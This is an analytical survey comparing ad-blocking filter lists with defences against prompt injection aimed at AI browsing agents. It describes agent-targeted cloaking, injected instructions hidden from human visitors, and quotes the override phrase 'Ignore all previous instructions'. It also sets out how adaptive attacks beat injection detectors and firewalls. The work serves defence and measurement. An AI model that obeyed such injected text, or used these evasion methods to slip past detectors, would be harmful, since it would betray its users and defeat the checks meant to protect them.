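The simplest response to a detection script is to block it. The rule `||pagefair.com^$third-party` blocks PageFair's script on every site that uses it, and an element rule can hide the warning on a particular site. A publisher can avoid the network rule by serving the script from its own domain or writing it into the page. Nithyanand, Khattak and colleagues tested three blocking extensions against scripts from 12 suppliers (*Adblocking and Counter-Blocking*, 2016). Scripts from six suppliers were each blocked by at least one extension, but Adblock Plus blocked only PageFair's. None of the extensions blocked the scripts from Google's advertising services, or from some servers that also deliver ordinary content.

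A blocker can also let the bait through. EasyList had a general rule that blocked files called `ads.js`, and its editors added an exception for Numerama so that the file would load and the site would not detect the blocker. If the bait file contains no advertisement, the user loses nothing by receiving it.

If the file does contain something unwanted, the blocker can substitute a harmless script that sets the variable the site looks for. Zhu and colleagues built an extension that intercepts the check itself and returns the result the site would get from a browser without a blocker. It worked on all 15 sites they tried, although they had to analyse each site's script first. They also tried rewriting scripts automatically, which removed the visible reaction on 352 of 428 sites and broke one site, but required a separate program between the browser and the web.

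Storey, Reisman and colleagues (2017), in *The Future of Ad Blocking*, argue that the blocker has the advantage. A browser gives extensions more power than it gives a page's scripts, so an extension can change what a script detects, and the script cannot switch the extension off. The argument assumes that the user controls the browser, and it concerns what blockers could do, which was much more than they did in practice. Mughees and colleagues compared Adblock Plus with and without EasyList's anti-adblock rules and found that the rules prevented a reaction on only about 19% of the 686 sites.

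A filter for agents may not need any of these replies. An ad blocker has to change the page a person sees, and the page's scripts can detect the change. A filter for agents can leave the page alone and edit only the copy of the text sent to the model, so the scripts have no change to detect. PixieBrix's extension loses this advantage because it hides and deletes elements in the page itself.

### Exceptions written for bait

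Letting bait through allowed advertisers to get exceptions added to EasyList. Alrizah and colleagues report that some advertising networks added elements to many websites, where the elements triggered anti-adblock scripts. EasyList's editors couldn't find every site involved, so they wrote general exceptions for those elements. Sites then used the exceptions to deliver advertisements. The paper's examples include the exception that jpost.com exploited.

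Something similar happened with scripts written directly into a page. EasyList's editors exempted advertising elements that these scripts used as bait, and developers responded by using more such scripts, including some that delivered advertisements. In May 2018 the editors began using a browser security feature that blocks all such scripts on a site, instead of exempting individual elements. Within six months they had applied it to 142 websites.

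An attacker could put the editors of an agent filter in the same position. Suppose a shop's checkout stops working whenever the filter deletes a certain paragraph. Users complain, and an editor exempts the paragraph. Anyone who can change the paragraph's text can then put an instruction in it. Leaving the original page intact would prevent most of these complaints and the exemptions that follow.

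### How many sites check for blockers

Estimates of how many sites use anti-adblock scripts range from 0.7% to 30.5%, mainly because the studies counted different things.

Nithyanand and colleagues grouped similar scripts from the 5,000 most popular sites, kept the groups that appeared on more than five sites, and inspected all 1,882 by hand. They found scripts that detect ad blockers on 335 sites (6.7%). This is a lower bound, since the method misses disguised code and scripts written for a single site.

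In February 2017, Mughees and colleagues loaded the home pages of the top 100,000 sites with and without Adblock Plus, and used a classifier to find the kinds of changes that a warning produces. After checking the results by hand, they counted 686 sites (0.7%) that reacted visibly to the blocker. The count excludes sites that detected blockers but showed no visible reaction.

Iqbal and colleagues ran two existing lists of anti-adblock rules over archived copies of the top 5,000 sites. The list with more matches flagged 331 sites in July 2016. They report this as 8.7%, apparently leaving out sites without a usable archived copy. Their method can find only scripts that list editors already knew about.

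Zhu and colleagues produced the highest figure by recording which parts of a site's scripts ran. They loaded each of the top 10,000 sites three times with AdBlock and three times without, and found that scripts on 30.5% of the sites consistently took a different path when AdBlock was on. They examined 1,000 of these sites by hand, and only 66 visibly reacted. If those 1,000 were typical of the sites with differences, about 2% of the top 10,000 visibly reacted, which is much closer to the figure from Mughees and colleagues.

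The 30.5% figure probably overstates how many sites set out to detect blockers, since a script can take a different path simply because an advertisement failed to load. Zhu and colleagues found no false alarms on 100 test sites, but those sites had no advertisements that could fail to load. The most common source of the differences was Google Analytics, on 614 sites, and the researchers could not determine what its script was checking or what it did with the result. The next most common sources were Google's DoubleClick and YouTube, whose scripts checked whether real advertisements had appeared and silently reported the result.

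All four studies used data from 2016 or 2017, so current rates may be quite different. Their most useful result here is that many sites that detected blockers did nothing a visitor would notice.

### Two lists against the same scripts

Iqbal and colleagues also compared two lists with the same purpose. One was Anti-Adblock Killer, which a maintainer called "reek" started in 2014. The other combined EasyList's anti-adblock sections with a companion list that hides warnings.

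| | Anti-Adblock Killer | EasyList's anti-adblock rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in July 2016 | 1,811 | 1,483 |
| Domains named in the rules | 1,415 | 1,394 |
| Domains with exceptions, compared with domains with blocking rules | About 1 to 1 | About 4 to 1 |
| Updates | About monthly from November 2015 | Almost daily |
| Scripts with a rule before they appeared on the site | 23% | 42% |
| Scripts with a rule within 100 days | 32% | 82% |
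| Matches in the top 5,000 sites, July 2016 | 331 | 16 |
| Matches in 99,396 popular sites, April 2017 | 4,931 | 182 |

The lists were similar in size but had only 282 domains in common. EasyList covered 185 of these first, and Anti-Adblock Killer 92. EasyList had a head start of more than two years, and its much larger number of users probably sent in more reports. It needed the exceptions because its general rules against advertising kept matching bait, which its editors then had to let through.

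Anti-Adblock Killer received no updates after November 2016, yet five months later it matched 27 times as many sites as the rival EasyList rules. Its rule against PageFair applied on every site, while EasyList's anti-adblock section covered only one PageFair file on one gaming site. About 97% of the sites that Anti-Adblock Killer matched used scripts from outside suppliers, so a few broad rules could match most of those sites even when the rules were out of date.

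The comparison counted only EasyList's anti-adblock sections, which is unfair to EasyList because its ordinary advertising rules already blocked PageFair on every site. Some of Anti-Adblock Killer's matches are also doubtful, because they involved scripts from Optimizely and Histats, companies better known for website testing and visitor statistics. The speed figures need caution too, since they seem to cover only scripts that each list eventually caught, and EasyList's rules caught few.

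### How sites recognise an agent

A site can detect many agents without bait, because their requests identify them. Every browser sends a line of text called a User-Agent, which names the software making the request. When ChatGPT opens a page for someone, it sends the name "ChatGPT-User". *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) lists three other signals: the network address, technical traits of the browser and its connection, and behaviour over time.

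Behaviour is the most useful signal for detecting agents that use an ordinary browser. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with people on a purpose-built website, where they booked flights, shopped and used a forum. Browser traits were of limited use because several agents shared them, but typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from one another. The resulting detector recognised all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection recognised one. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines such behaviour with the timing of network traffic. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) examines whether a site could identify the model behind an agent, and notes that an attacker could then tailor text to that model's weaknesses.

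Once a site recognises an agent, it can use cloaking, which means serving the agent a different page from the one people see. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) described how such a page could deliver injected instructions that no human visitor would see. Chen and colleagues cite an October 2025 demonstration by the security company SPLX, in which OpenAI's Atlas browser accepted a defamatory biography from a page meant only for AI systems. Cloudflare, which delivers pages for many websites, can use the same technique defensively by sending misbehaving bots to decoy pages.

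### What sites show agents

Chen and colleagues measured how common such treatment was in October 2026. They requested pages from popular websites under 15 names, including those of AI agents, using the same software and connection each time. They mixed in three requests under Chrome's name to see how much each page changed by itself. Simply comparing two Chrome copies would have wrongly flagged 7.2% of sites. Correcting for these changes reduced false alarms to 0.9%, and the method still found 97% of the differences they had planted on test pages.

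Of the 4,705 sites that could be compared, about 74% gave "ChatGPT-User" the same page as Chrome, 21% refused it and 5% gave it an altered page. Most of the alterations had little to do with AI, since an invented research bot also received altered pages on 2.9% of sites.

Only four sites sent agents, but not browsers, text addressed to AI systems. Two served documentation for coding agents, and one added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher that was evidently *Time*, included sponsored copy from a bank in its pages for AI systems. It left that copy out of the pages it sent to people and Google's search crawler.

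Phrase patterns drawn from research on prompt injection matched only one of these four sites. The researchers found the other three by reading the text that appeared only in the agents' copies. The same patterns matched 76 other sites that served the matching text to everyone. At present, a search of ordinary browser copies would therefore find nearly all the text that such patterns can match, but it would miss the sponsored page.

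The study's count of four sites is a lower bound, because it may have missed the sites that matter most. The researchers sampled the home page and up to two other pages on each site, and a new scam site would be unlikely to rank among the 10,000 most popular. They also could not send requests from an AI company's own network addresses, which some sites use to verify an agent. They could check the effect of this only by asking Anthropic's page fetcher to open 326 pages. The real fetcher received 77% of the pages that had been blocked for the researchers' imitation of it, so sites clearly distinguish the two.

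Cloaking can also mislead an agent by leaving things out. When six language models answered questions from both a shortened page and the full page, their answers differed materially 61 to 78 percentage points more often than when they answered from two ordinary copies. Filters can't correct this because they only remove text.

### What list editors can no longer see

Ad blocking never had this problem to the same degree. Advertisers earn money when people see their advertisements, so they have to show them to the people who might report them. Storey and colleagues add that American and European rules require advertisements to be recognisable, which limits how far advertisers can disguise them. Chen and colleagues note that people could notice even cloaking aimed at search engines, because they clicked on a result and found a different page. The user of an agent often sees only its answer,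 not the pages it read.

If a site shows an injected instruction only to agents, an editor who opens the address to check an agent's report will see a clean page. The report will then look mistaken, like one from a user whose ads come from adware on their own computer.

The agent could attach a copy of what it received to its report. That would preserve the evidence, but the editor would have to trust the copy, and a dishonest reporter could fake one to get a competitor's site onto the list. Several matching reports from unrelated users would be more convincing, but the editor might never receive that many if the site served the instruction to only a few agents.

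Automated monitoring has the same weakness. Iqbal and colleagues found that some sites gave the Internet Archive's crawler an error page, and a site could just as easily give a filter list's crawler a harmless page. An editor could give the crawler an agent's name, but about a fifth of popular sites would refuse it, and it would still not receive pages reserved for the real agent. The crawler would also have to request each page in more than one format, because servers send some versions only to software that asks for them. Chen and colleagues found 19 sites that addressed AI systems in a simplified text version of this kind. Three of these tried to steer the model, for example by telling it how to describe the company.

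Comparing copies of a page is a better way to find cloaked text than searching for phrases, because it works whatever the wording. It also takes little computing time, with the main crawl covering 19,678 pages in about two hours on one computer. Sorting the results takes more work. A language model flagged 177 sites as having text for AI systems, but most of that text was block notices and sign-in prompts. People then had to read the flagged passages to find the four real cases, none of which was an obvious attack.

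### A filter inside the agent's browser

One answer to cloaking is to run the filter in the agent's own browser, where it receives whatever page the site sends to the agent. Cloaking then gives the attacker no protection if the filter list already has a rule for the injected instruction. A copied template beginning "Ignore all previous instructions" would match on a cloaked page as well as on an open one.

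The filter still works only if someone has written the rule. Cloaking hides new wording from the editors, so it lengthens the update delay, possibly without limit. It also weakens the general rules against invisible text, because an attacker doesn't need to hide an instruction on a page that no person will open.

An agent could check for this itself. Chen and colleagues recommend that AI search services fetch each page a second time as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. This would catch cloaking based on the agent's name, but not a site that recognised both requests by their network address. The check is also harder on pages behind a login, where a second visit might repeat an action or show different information.

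Agents that work inside a person's normal browser are less exposed to cloaking by name or IP address, because their requests can look like the user's own. The site then has to identify the agent by its behaviour, which it can observe only after the page has loaded. It could still add text to that page or alter the next one.

Agents could also stop identifying themselves as AI. In the October 2026 measurements, 61% of the refusals sent to software using an AI name disappeared when the same software identified itself as Chrome. Chen and colleagues prefer the opposite approach, in which agents prove their identity with a cryptographic signature so that sites can admit the honest ones. Signatures would probably reduce refusals, but they would also let a site serve a page only to one company's agents, with near certainty. An independent editor could not get that page, so the list would depend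 on the company to share what its agents had received.

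## Classifiers in place of hand-written rules

A classifier might recognise an injected instruction that no editor has seen, including one hidden by cloaking. Researchers first tried classifiers in ad blocking, mostly to save editors' labour. Later classifiers built to detect injections do well on standard tests, but most fail once someone designs an attack against them.

### Classifiers trained on filter lists

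Because so few people maintain filter lists, researchers looked for ways to find advertisements, or write the rules, automatically.

*AdGraph* (Iqbal, Snyder and colleagues, 2020) uses a modified browser to record a page's elements, scripts and requests in a graph that shows which of them created or fetched which others. A classifier then decides whether to block each request based on its place in the graph and features of its address. An advertiser who changes only the address leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. On 10,000 popular sites, AdGraph agreed with human-made filter lists 95.33% of the time. Its training labels came from the same kind of list, so this figure mainly measures how well it imitates the lists' editors.

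*AutoFR* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2023) generates rules instead. It tries candidate rules on a site, measures how many advertisements and how much other content disappear, and keeps the rules that do best. The user decides how much loss of other content to accept. AutoFR takes a few minutes per site, and its rules blocked 86% of advertisements, compared with 87% for EasyList.

*Filter List Generation for Underserved Regions* (Sjösten, Snyder and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar idea to Albanian, Hungarian and Sri Lankan websites. A classifier identified ads by their image and position on the page, so it did not depend on the language. The researchers then traced each ad back to the requests that delivered it and wrote rules to block them. On 6,475 pages, the new rules blocked 3,349 items that existing lists had missed.

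The last two systems produce ordinary rules, which an editor can read, narrow or delete. AdGraph's decisions are harder to correct one at a time.

### Recognising advertisements by sight

All these methods use features that people don't see, such as addresses and HTML, which an advertiser can change without changing the advertisement. In 2017, Storey and colleagues proposed perceptual ad blocking, in which a blocker ignores these features and looks for what a person would notice, such as the word "Sponsored" or the industry's standard AdChoices icon. To defeat this approach, the industry would have to agree on a new label.

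They also questioned the common belief that the arms race would escalate forever. Their model has four states: the visitor sees the advertisements, the blocker hides them, the site detects the blocker, or the blocker disables the detection too. They divided the moves between these states into three smaller contests and argued that blockers could gain a lasting advantage in each. They cautiously forecast that users had "reasons to be optimistic" if the law stayed favourable and some browsers continued to support blockers.

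Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues replied in *AdVersarial* (2018) that a program does not recognise an advertisement the way a person does. They tested seven image classifiers, including two they had trained to imitate a project by Adblock Plus, and fooled all of them with changes that people would hardly notice. In one attack, a publisher covered the page with a nearly transparent pattern, and the classifier missed every advertisement on the test pages. Any publisher could have reused the 20-kilobyte pattern. In another attack, one Facebook user's picture made the classifier mark a different user's post as an advertisement.

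Tramèr and colleagues think the blocker is at an inherent disadvantage. An attacker can download it and experiment for as long as necessary, while the blocker, running on an ordinary computer, must decide within a fraction of a second and avoid false positives. People also cannot check an image classifier the way they can check a proposed filter rule before adding it to a list.

Their paper also describes how far real blockers had adopted the idea by 2019. uBlock Origin searched Facebook posts for the "Sponsored" caption, and Adblock Plus supported rules that matched images. Facebook responded by scrambling the HTML behind the caption and adding hidden copies of it to ordinary posts, so that an imprecise rule would remove those posts too.

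Ad blockers in 2026, including Brave and uBlock Origin, still rely mainly on filter lists. Perceptual blocking never replaced those lists, so neither the optimistic forecast nor the reply to it has been fully tested.

### What an injection detector does

An injection detector scores how likely a piece of content is to contain an injected instruction before an agent reads it. The operator chooses a threshold, and the detector flags anything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless pages.

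Zhang and colleagues built their detector, BrowseSafe, by training a mid-sized language model on 11,039 web pages with and without injections. They based the pages on content that a widely used browser agent had retrieved. BrowseSafe checks the raw HTML rather than a summary, which an attacker could influence. It splits long pages into chunks and classifies them in parallel. If it flags any chunk, it withholds the whole page and gives the agent a short explanation that does not repeat the suspicious text.

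The researchers tested it and several other models on 3,680 further pages. The false-alarm rates below follow from the accuracy figures they published.

| Detector | Injections caught | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2, larger version | 22% | Under 1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, medium reasoning | 66% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 79% | About 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longest reasoning | 80% | About 5% |
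| BrowseSafe | 84% | About 2% |

The BrowseSafe paper reports that its classifier's threshold gives 1% false alarms, but the paper's results imply about 1.7%. Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer for 669 of the pages, and the paper counts each refusal as a detection. Sonnet 4.5 also took more than 20 seconds per page, while BrowseSafe took less than one.

Under the withholding policy, a low threshold can block many harmless pages. If each chunk of a harmless page had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, BrowseSafe would withhold almost 10% of harmless ten-chunk pages.

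Across all the models tested, attacks were easiest to detect in hidden parts of the page, such as HTML comments, and harder to detect when worked into visible text. Average accuracy was 85% for openly worded commands and 75% for instructions disguised as ordinary content. Attacks in languages other than English were the hardest type to detect. Rules against hidden text or familiar phrases would already catch many of the easy cases, so adding a classifier to them would help less than its overall score implies.

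### Probes and the shape of a conversation

Another kind of detector needs less computation because it reuses calculations that the agent's model has already made. This detector, called a probe, is a small classifier trained on hidden states, the long series of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) report in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that Anthropic runs such probes on the outputs of agents' tools in many of its products.

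Probes for injection had scored almost perfectly on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks for agents in banking, travel, office work and Slack. Kale and Vishwanath suspected that part of this success came from something other than the injection. They built a classifier that used only seven numbers, such as the number of earlier messages and the length of the latest tool output, and had no access to the model or the words. On the standard test it reached an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00.

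The attacks in the test tended to come at predictable points in a conversation and to make the text longer. To remove those clues, the researchers compared each attack with the same point in the same task without the injection. In one task, for example, the agent opened a bill that did or did not contain an instruction to send money elsewhere. The researchers also replaced the instruction with a harmless meeting notice in the same formatting.

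Across six models, the standard probe wrongly flagged a median of 80% of the clean moments and 98% of the harmless notices. Adding cases of both kinds to the training data and using a slightly different classifier reduced these figures to 17% and 11%. The new examples accounted for most of the change, since the new classifier trained on the old data still flagged 59% and 95%.

The improved probe, with its threshold set on normal traffic, caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in applications the probe had trained on, and 82% in new applications. The study did not test attackers who knew about the probe. All its data came from AgentDojo, so the probe may have learned other peculiarities of that benchmark.

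BrowseSafe describes a similar problem. Its early models memorised vocabulary common in attacks, until the developers added harmless pages with similar features to the training data. Adding three such features to a page lowered the average accuracy of the tested models from 90% to 81%. A training set therefore needs harmless pages that look like attacks as much as it needs attacks, and collecting them is like what EasyList's editors do when they investigate false positives.

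### Firewalls and the user's task

Neither BrowseSafe nor a filter list uses the user's request, which often determines whether an instruction is out of place. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a defence that does, which they call a firewall. A second language model receives the user's request and each tool output, then rewrites the output without any suspicious instructions. The agent reads only the rewritten version.

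With GPT-4o as the agent, the firewall reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks from 58% to zero. Under attack, the agent completed 69% of its tasks with the firewall, up from 50% without it. When there was no attack, the firewall lowered task completion from 83% to 74%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that failed repeatedly and attributed only two of the failures to text the firewall had removed.

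In the kettle example, a firewall could edit the customer's review instead of deleting it. But it needs another model call for every page, which takes much more compute than matching phrases.

*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) looks at the agent's intentions instead. Its system, IntentGuard, has the model list the instructions it intends to follow before it answers. A separate program then searches for the source of each one. If an instruction came from a web page, the system either asks the user or hides that passage and runs the model again. A professor's homework instructions in an email would not trigger the defense unless the model planned to follow them.

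IntentGuard is perhaps the closest counterpart to perceptual ad blocking. An advertisement has to be recognisable to people, and an injected instruction has to work on the agent, however it is disguised. In one set of web tasks, IntentGuard reduced the success of an adaptive attack from 100% to 8.5%. It works only if the instructions the model lists are the ones it then follows, and an attacker may be able to make them differ.

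### When the attacker adapts

Most of these results come from fixed collections of attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and keeps revising the attack until it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive attacks to 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

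Four of the defences were detectors. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful, so a detector could have flagged them only by also flagging much more legitimate text.

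The automated attacker received each detector's score after every attempt and had plenty of computing power. Real attackers usually have less information, and the study did not measure how much the attacks cost. The study shows that these defences can be beaten, but not how often ordinary attacks would beat them. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence because these stop unsophisticated attempts, and most injections found on the public web so far are unsophisticated.

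The firewall also did worse against a determined attacker. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, Bhagwatkar and colleagues first used standard attacks, then more deceptive templates, and finally a model that revised its attempts in response to the defence. The standard attacks never got past the firewall, but by the end attacks had succeeded in 30% of cases. On the same tasks, the attack success rate against PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections, rose from 8% to 75.5%.

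### Training against a moving attacker

Two studies from September 2026 trained the agent's own model against an attacker that improved at the same time. This training makes the agent itself more resistant, so a filter could still run in front of it.

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the harmful request looked like part of the normal work and took effect a few steps later, without changing the attacker's goal. The attacks' success rate rose from 8% to 54% against TSGuard, a detector that checks an agent's steps, and from 15% to 33% against PIGuard.

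They then set up a training loop. In each round, a search program looked for attacks that still worked, especially those the agent was slow to detect, and the researchers trained the agent on its failures. They also rewarded it for making progress on the user's task, so it could not do well by refusing everything. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 36.4% to 4.2%. On two other collections, whose attacks adapt to the defence, the rates were 8.1% and 12.4%. Both collections use AgentDojo's tasks, so they tested the agent on new attacks in familiar settings.

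In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained both an attacker and an agent with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The attacker could place several instructions in one task and revise the later ones after seeing how the agent reacted. Each side also practised against earlier versions of its opponent. This training reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 41.3% to 25.8%. The researchers then trained the agent on successful examples from two larger models, which reduced the rate to 0.2%. Over the whole process, the share of tasks the agent completed safely rose from 39.6% to 76.2%.

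When four saved attackers had two attempts each, at least one attempt succeeded in 5% of cases. New attackers trained against the finished agent succeeded at most 0.6% of the time. But on AgentLAB, a benchmark from another group, attacks still succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 37.4% for the untrained model. The examples from larger models made little difference there, since the rate was already 15.8% before that step.

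The same adaptive attacks succeeded only 0.8% of the time against GPT-5.4, which did not have CoER's training. But the attacker had learned against a much smaller model and might have done better with practice against GPT-5.4.

| Defence | Standard attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta SecAlign, a trained model | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
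| PromptArmor | 8% | 75.5% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
| Firewall | 0% | 30% | Its developers |
| CoDeL | 4.2% | 8.1% and 12.4% | Its developers |
| CoER | 0.4% | 0.2%, or 5% within eight attempts | Its developers |

The tests used different tasks, agents and attackers, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The three lowest adaptive results all come from the defences' own developers. Nasr and colleagues' work suggests waiting until outsiders have tried to break those defences before relying on the results.

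### Eight pages in a million

Khodayari and colleagues' search of the public web implies that about eight pages per million contain injections. Injections this rare are a problem for detectors even without an adaptive attacker. In a million pages, a detector that catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages would find seven or eight injections and raise about 10,000 false alarms, or roughly 1,300 for each injection found.

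An agent that opened 100 random pages a day would have one false alarm a day and encounter a real injection about once every three and a half years. If users had to make a decision about each alarm, most would soon approve everything or turn the detector off.

Ad blockers have this problem much less because ads are common. An ad classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests causes some damage, but most of what it blocks may still be ads.

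Operators can send flagged pages to a slower, more careful second check, as the BrowseSafe paper suggests for borderline cases. In the table below, the second check catches 95% of the injections it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless pages.

| Injected pages per million | Found by first detector | False alarms | Found by both | False alarms after second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.6 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 100 |
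| 80 | 76 | 10,000 | 72 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 9,025 | 99 |

At the lowest rate, the second check reduces the ratio to about 14 false alarms for each real find. Running it only on flagged pages also saves time. At one second per page, checking 10,000 flagged pages takes less than three hours, while checking all one million pages would take more than 11 days.

The calculation assumes that the second check is no more likely to make mistakes on flagged pages than on others. But many flagged pages would be security articles and code samples, which are difficult for any detector. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20% of the flagged pages, 2,000 false alarms would remain. It also gives an attacker another chance to avoid detection, because an injection that gets past either detector reaches the agent.

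But the rate of eight per million is a lower bound. If the true rate were ten times higher, the first detector would still raise about 130 false alarms for each attack it caught. Kale and Vishwanath assumed that 1% of tool outputs contained an attack, the rate in the table's last row. They acknowledge that this is higher than estimates for web pages, though close to an estimate for CVs. A single threshold is therefore unlikely to suit both an agent that browses widely and one that screens job applications.

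A better first detector also lowers running costs by sending fewer tool outputs to the second check. At the default threshold, in familiar applications, the standard probe sent it a median of 315,000 per million, and the improved probe sent 74,000.

### Retraining as another kind of update

A classifier avoids part of the list's update problem. BrowseSafe's developers trained versions of it without certain material, then tested them on that material. The F1 score, which combines the share of injections caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.905 in the ordinary test, 0.935 on unfamiliar websites and 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack. It fell to 0.788 when attackers put instructions in unfamiliar parts of the page, so the classifier still depended on its training data.

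In Yang and colleagues' experiments, attack success rose from 27% to 66% when they stopped training the agent but kept training the attacker. When they fixed the attacks instead, the agent learned to resist nearly all of them within a few rounds and then improved little. When they trained both, attack success fell from 29% to 3% over ten rounds. A classifier that isn't retrained is therefore likely to become less effective as attackers study it, as an old filter list does.

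Retraining can also take longer than writing a rule. Developers have to collect examples of the new attack, add similar harmless text, train the model and check that its other decisions have not worsened. Even then, retraining might not correct a particular false positive and could create errors elsewhere, so a classifier may need a list of exceptions too.

Training examples can be a weakness. Tramèr and colleagues warn that if an ad blocker learns from material its users submit, an advertiser could submit misleading examples. An attacker could do the same to an injection detector trained on reports from people's agents, and the detector's developers would find a bad example harder to spot than a bad rule.

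For a shared list, the classifier may be more useful as part of automated monitoring, with editors turning what it finds into rules. False alarms would then take up editors' time but not interrupt anyone's browsing. Catching an instruction written for one person's agent would still require a detector that runs when the agent reads it.

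## Money, bargaining and the cost of a miss

A filter list needs editors, whether paid or volunteer. The company behind Adblock Plus raised money by charging some advertisers to exempt their ads from its blocker. A company that makes a filter for agents could make a similar deal with few of the people who place injected instructions, and not with thieves, whose attacks do the most damage when the filter misses them.

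### Who pays for ad blocking

Volunteers maintain EasyList. Some browser makers, such as Brave, pay for ad blocking as a feature of their product, and some blockers charge their users. eyeo, the Cologne company that makes Adblock Plus, gives its extension away and earns money from advertisers through a programme called Acceptable Ads.

*Measuring the Impact and Perception of Acceptable Advertisements*, by Walls, Kilmer and colleagues, describes how the Acceptable Ads programme began. In May 2011 Wladimir Palant, the creator of Adblock Plus, published criteria for ads that users might tolerate. An acceptable ad has no animation or sound, carries a label, and does not interrupt the text. Palant co-founded eyeo that August, and by the end of the year Adblock Plus had a second default list alongside EasyList. The new list consists mainly of exception rules that override EasyList, so users see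 the exempted ads unless they switch the list off.

Walls and his co-authors extracted 988 versions of this allow-list from its public archive. The list grew from 9 filters in 2011 to 5,936 in April 2015, and eyeo added or modified an average of 11.4 filters every 1.5 days. The researchers also visited the home pages of the 5,000 most popular sites, and at least one filter matched something on 59% of them.

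The list named only 316 of the 5,000 popular sites, so the 59% figure does not measure how many had a deal with eyeo. Most of the other matches came from general exceptions for advertising companies, especially Google. The most common of these allowed a script that records whether an advertisement led to a purchase. Some exceptions matched files that EasyList would not have blocked anyway.

A company that wants an exemption applies to eyeo, changes its ads to meet the criteria and signs a private agreement. Google, Microsoft and Amazon paid, but eyeo did not disclose how much. It said about 90% of the companies on the list paid nothing. According to the Bundeskartellamt (2019), Germany's competition authority, the fee applies to larger advertisers and the firms that sell advertising space for others.

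The programme has since grown much larger. eyeo's *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026) estimates that 1.1 billion people used an ad blocker in the last quarter of 2025, 629 million of them on mobile devices, and that more than 400 million used software that takes part in Acceptable Ads. eyeo sells access to these users, so it benefits from a high figure. It counts as a user anyone who chose a product that offers ad blocking, including some browsers and VPNs.

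The most recent revenue figures are for 2020. *Adblock Plus parent company Eyeo grows strongly* (Ochs, 2022) reported revenue of €55.8 million, a profit of €11.6 million and 216 employees. According to eyeo, the programme reached 200 million users that year, which works out at about 28 cents of revenue per user. Even that small amount pays for a far larger staff than EasyList's handful of volunteers.

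### What publishers lose

Estimates of what ad blocking costs publishers mostly come from companies with a stake in the answer. Walls and colleagues cite PageFair's estimate that blocking cost Google $887 million in the second quarter of 2013. PageFair sold publishers a way to show ads to people with blockers and paid eyeo for its own exemption. Fortune (2016) reported that the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung told a court it was losing a mid-six-figure sum in euros each year.

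Counting every blocked ad as lost income would overstate the loss. eyeo's 2026 report cites research in which ad-blocker users spent 10 to 20% less time on a page when forced to see banner ads, and gave the banners less attention. An ad shown to someone who has tried to avoid it is probably worth less than an average one.

### A settlement or a toll

eyeo presents Acceptable Ads as a settlement. In eyeo's *Understanding EasyList*, the company argues that websites need income and that users will accept modest ads in return for free content. Publishers can stop trying to get around the blocker, which is expensive and tends to provoke stricter rules.

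Some publishers have called the programme extortion, because eyeo distributes the software that blocks their ads and then charges for an exemption. Walls and colleagues also found 61 groups of exceptions that eyeo had added without its usual step of posting them on its forum for users to comment on. Many were for large companies, and one allowed Google's search ads on almost any site.

Whether users agreed to the settlement is also uncertain. eyeo reports that 96% of them have the allow-list switched on, though the same report gives an opt-out rate of 6%. Both figures partly reflect the default setting, because people who have never heard of the allow-list count as accepting it. In 2015 Walls and colleagues asked 305 people about 15 exempted ads. The respondents disagreed about most of the ads, but in almost 90% of the responses to one format, a grid mixing ads with links to articles, they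 said the ads were hard to tell from the content. eyeo's own criteria ruled out ads that were hard to tell from content.

German courts have considered both readings for more than a decade. A Hamburg court ruled for eyeo in 2015. In 2016, the court hearing Süddeutsche Zeitung's case accepted the settlement view, reasoning that the programme gave publishers a way to earn money. A few months later, a higher court in Cologne came closer to the toll view when it allowed ad blocking but barred eyeo from charging the publisher Axel Springer for exemptions (Fortune, 2016).

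The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, sided with eyeo in 2018. According to JD Supra's *German Federal Court*, it found that eyeo was pursuing its own business model and was not deliberately obstructing competitors. In an antitrust case in October 2019, the same court said that eyeo might dominate the market for access to its users if websites had no other commercially viable way to reach them. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that a finding of dominance would require a lower court to weigh all the interests involved and could make the blocker unlawful.

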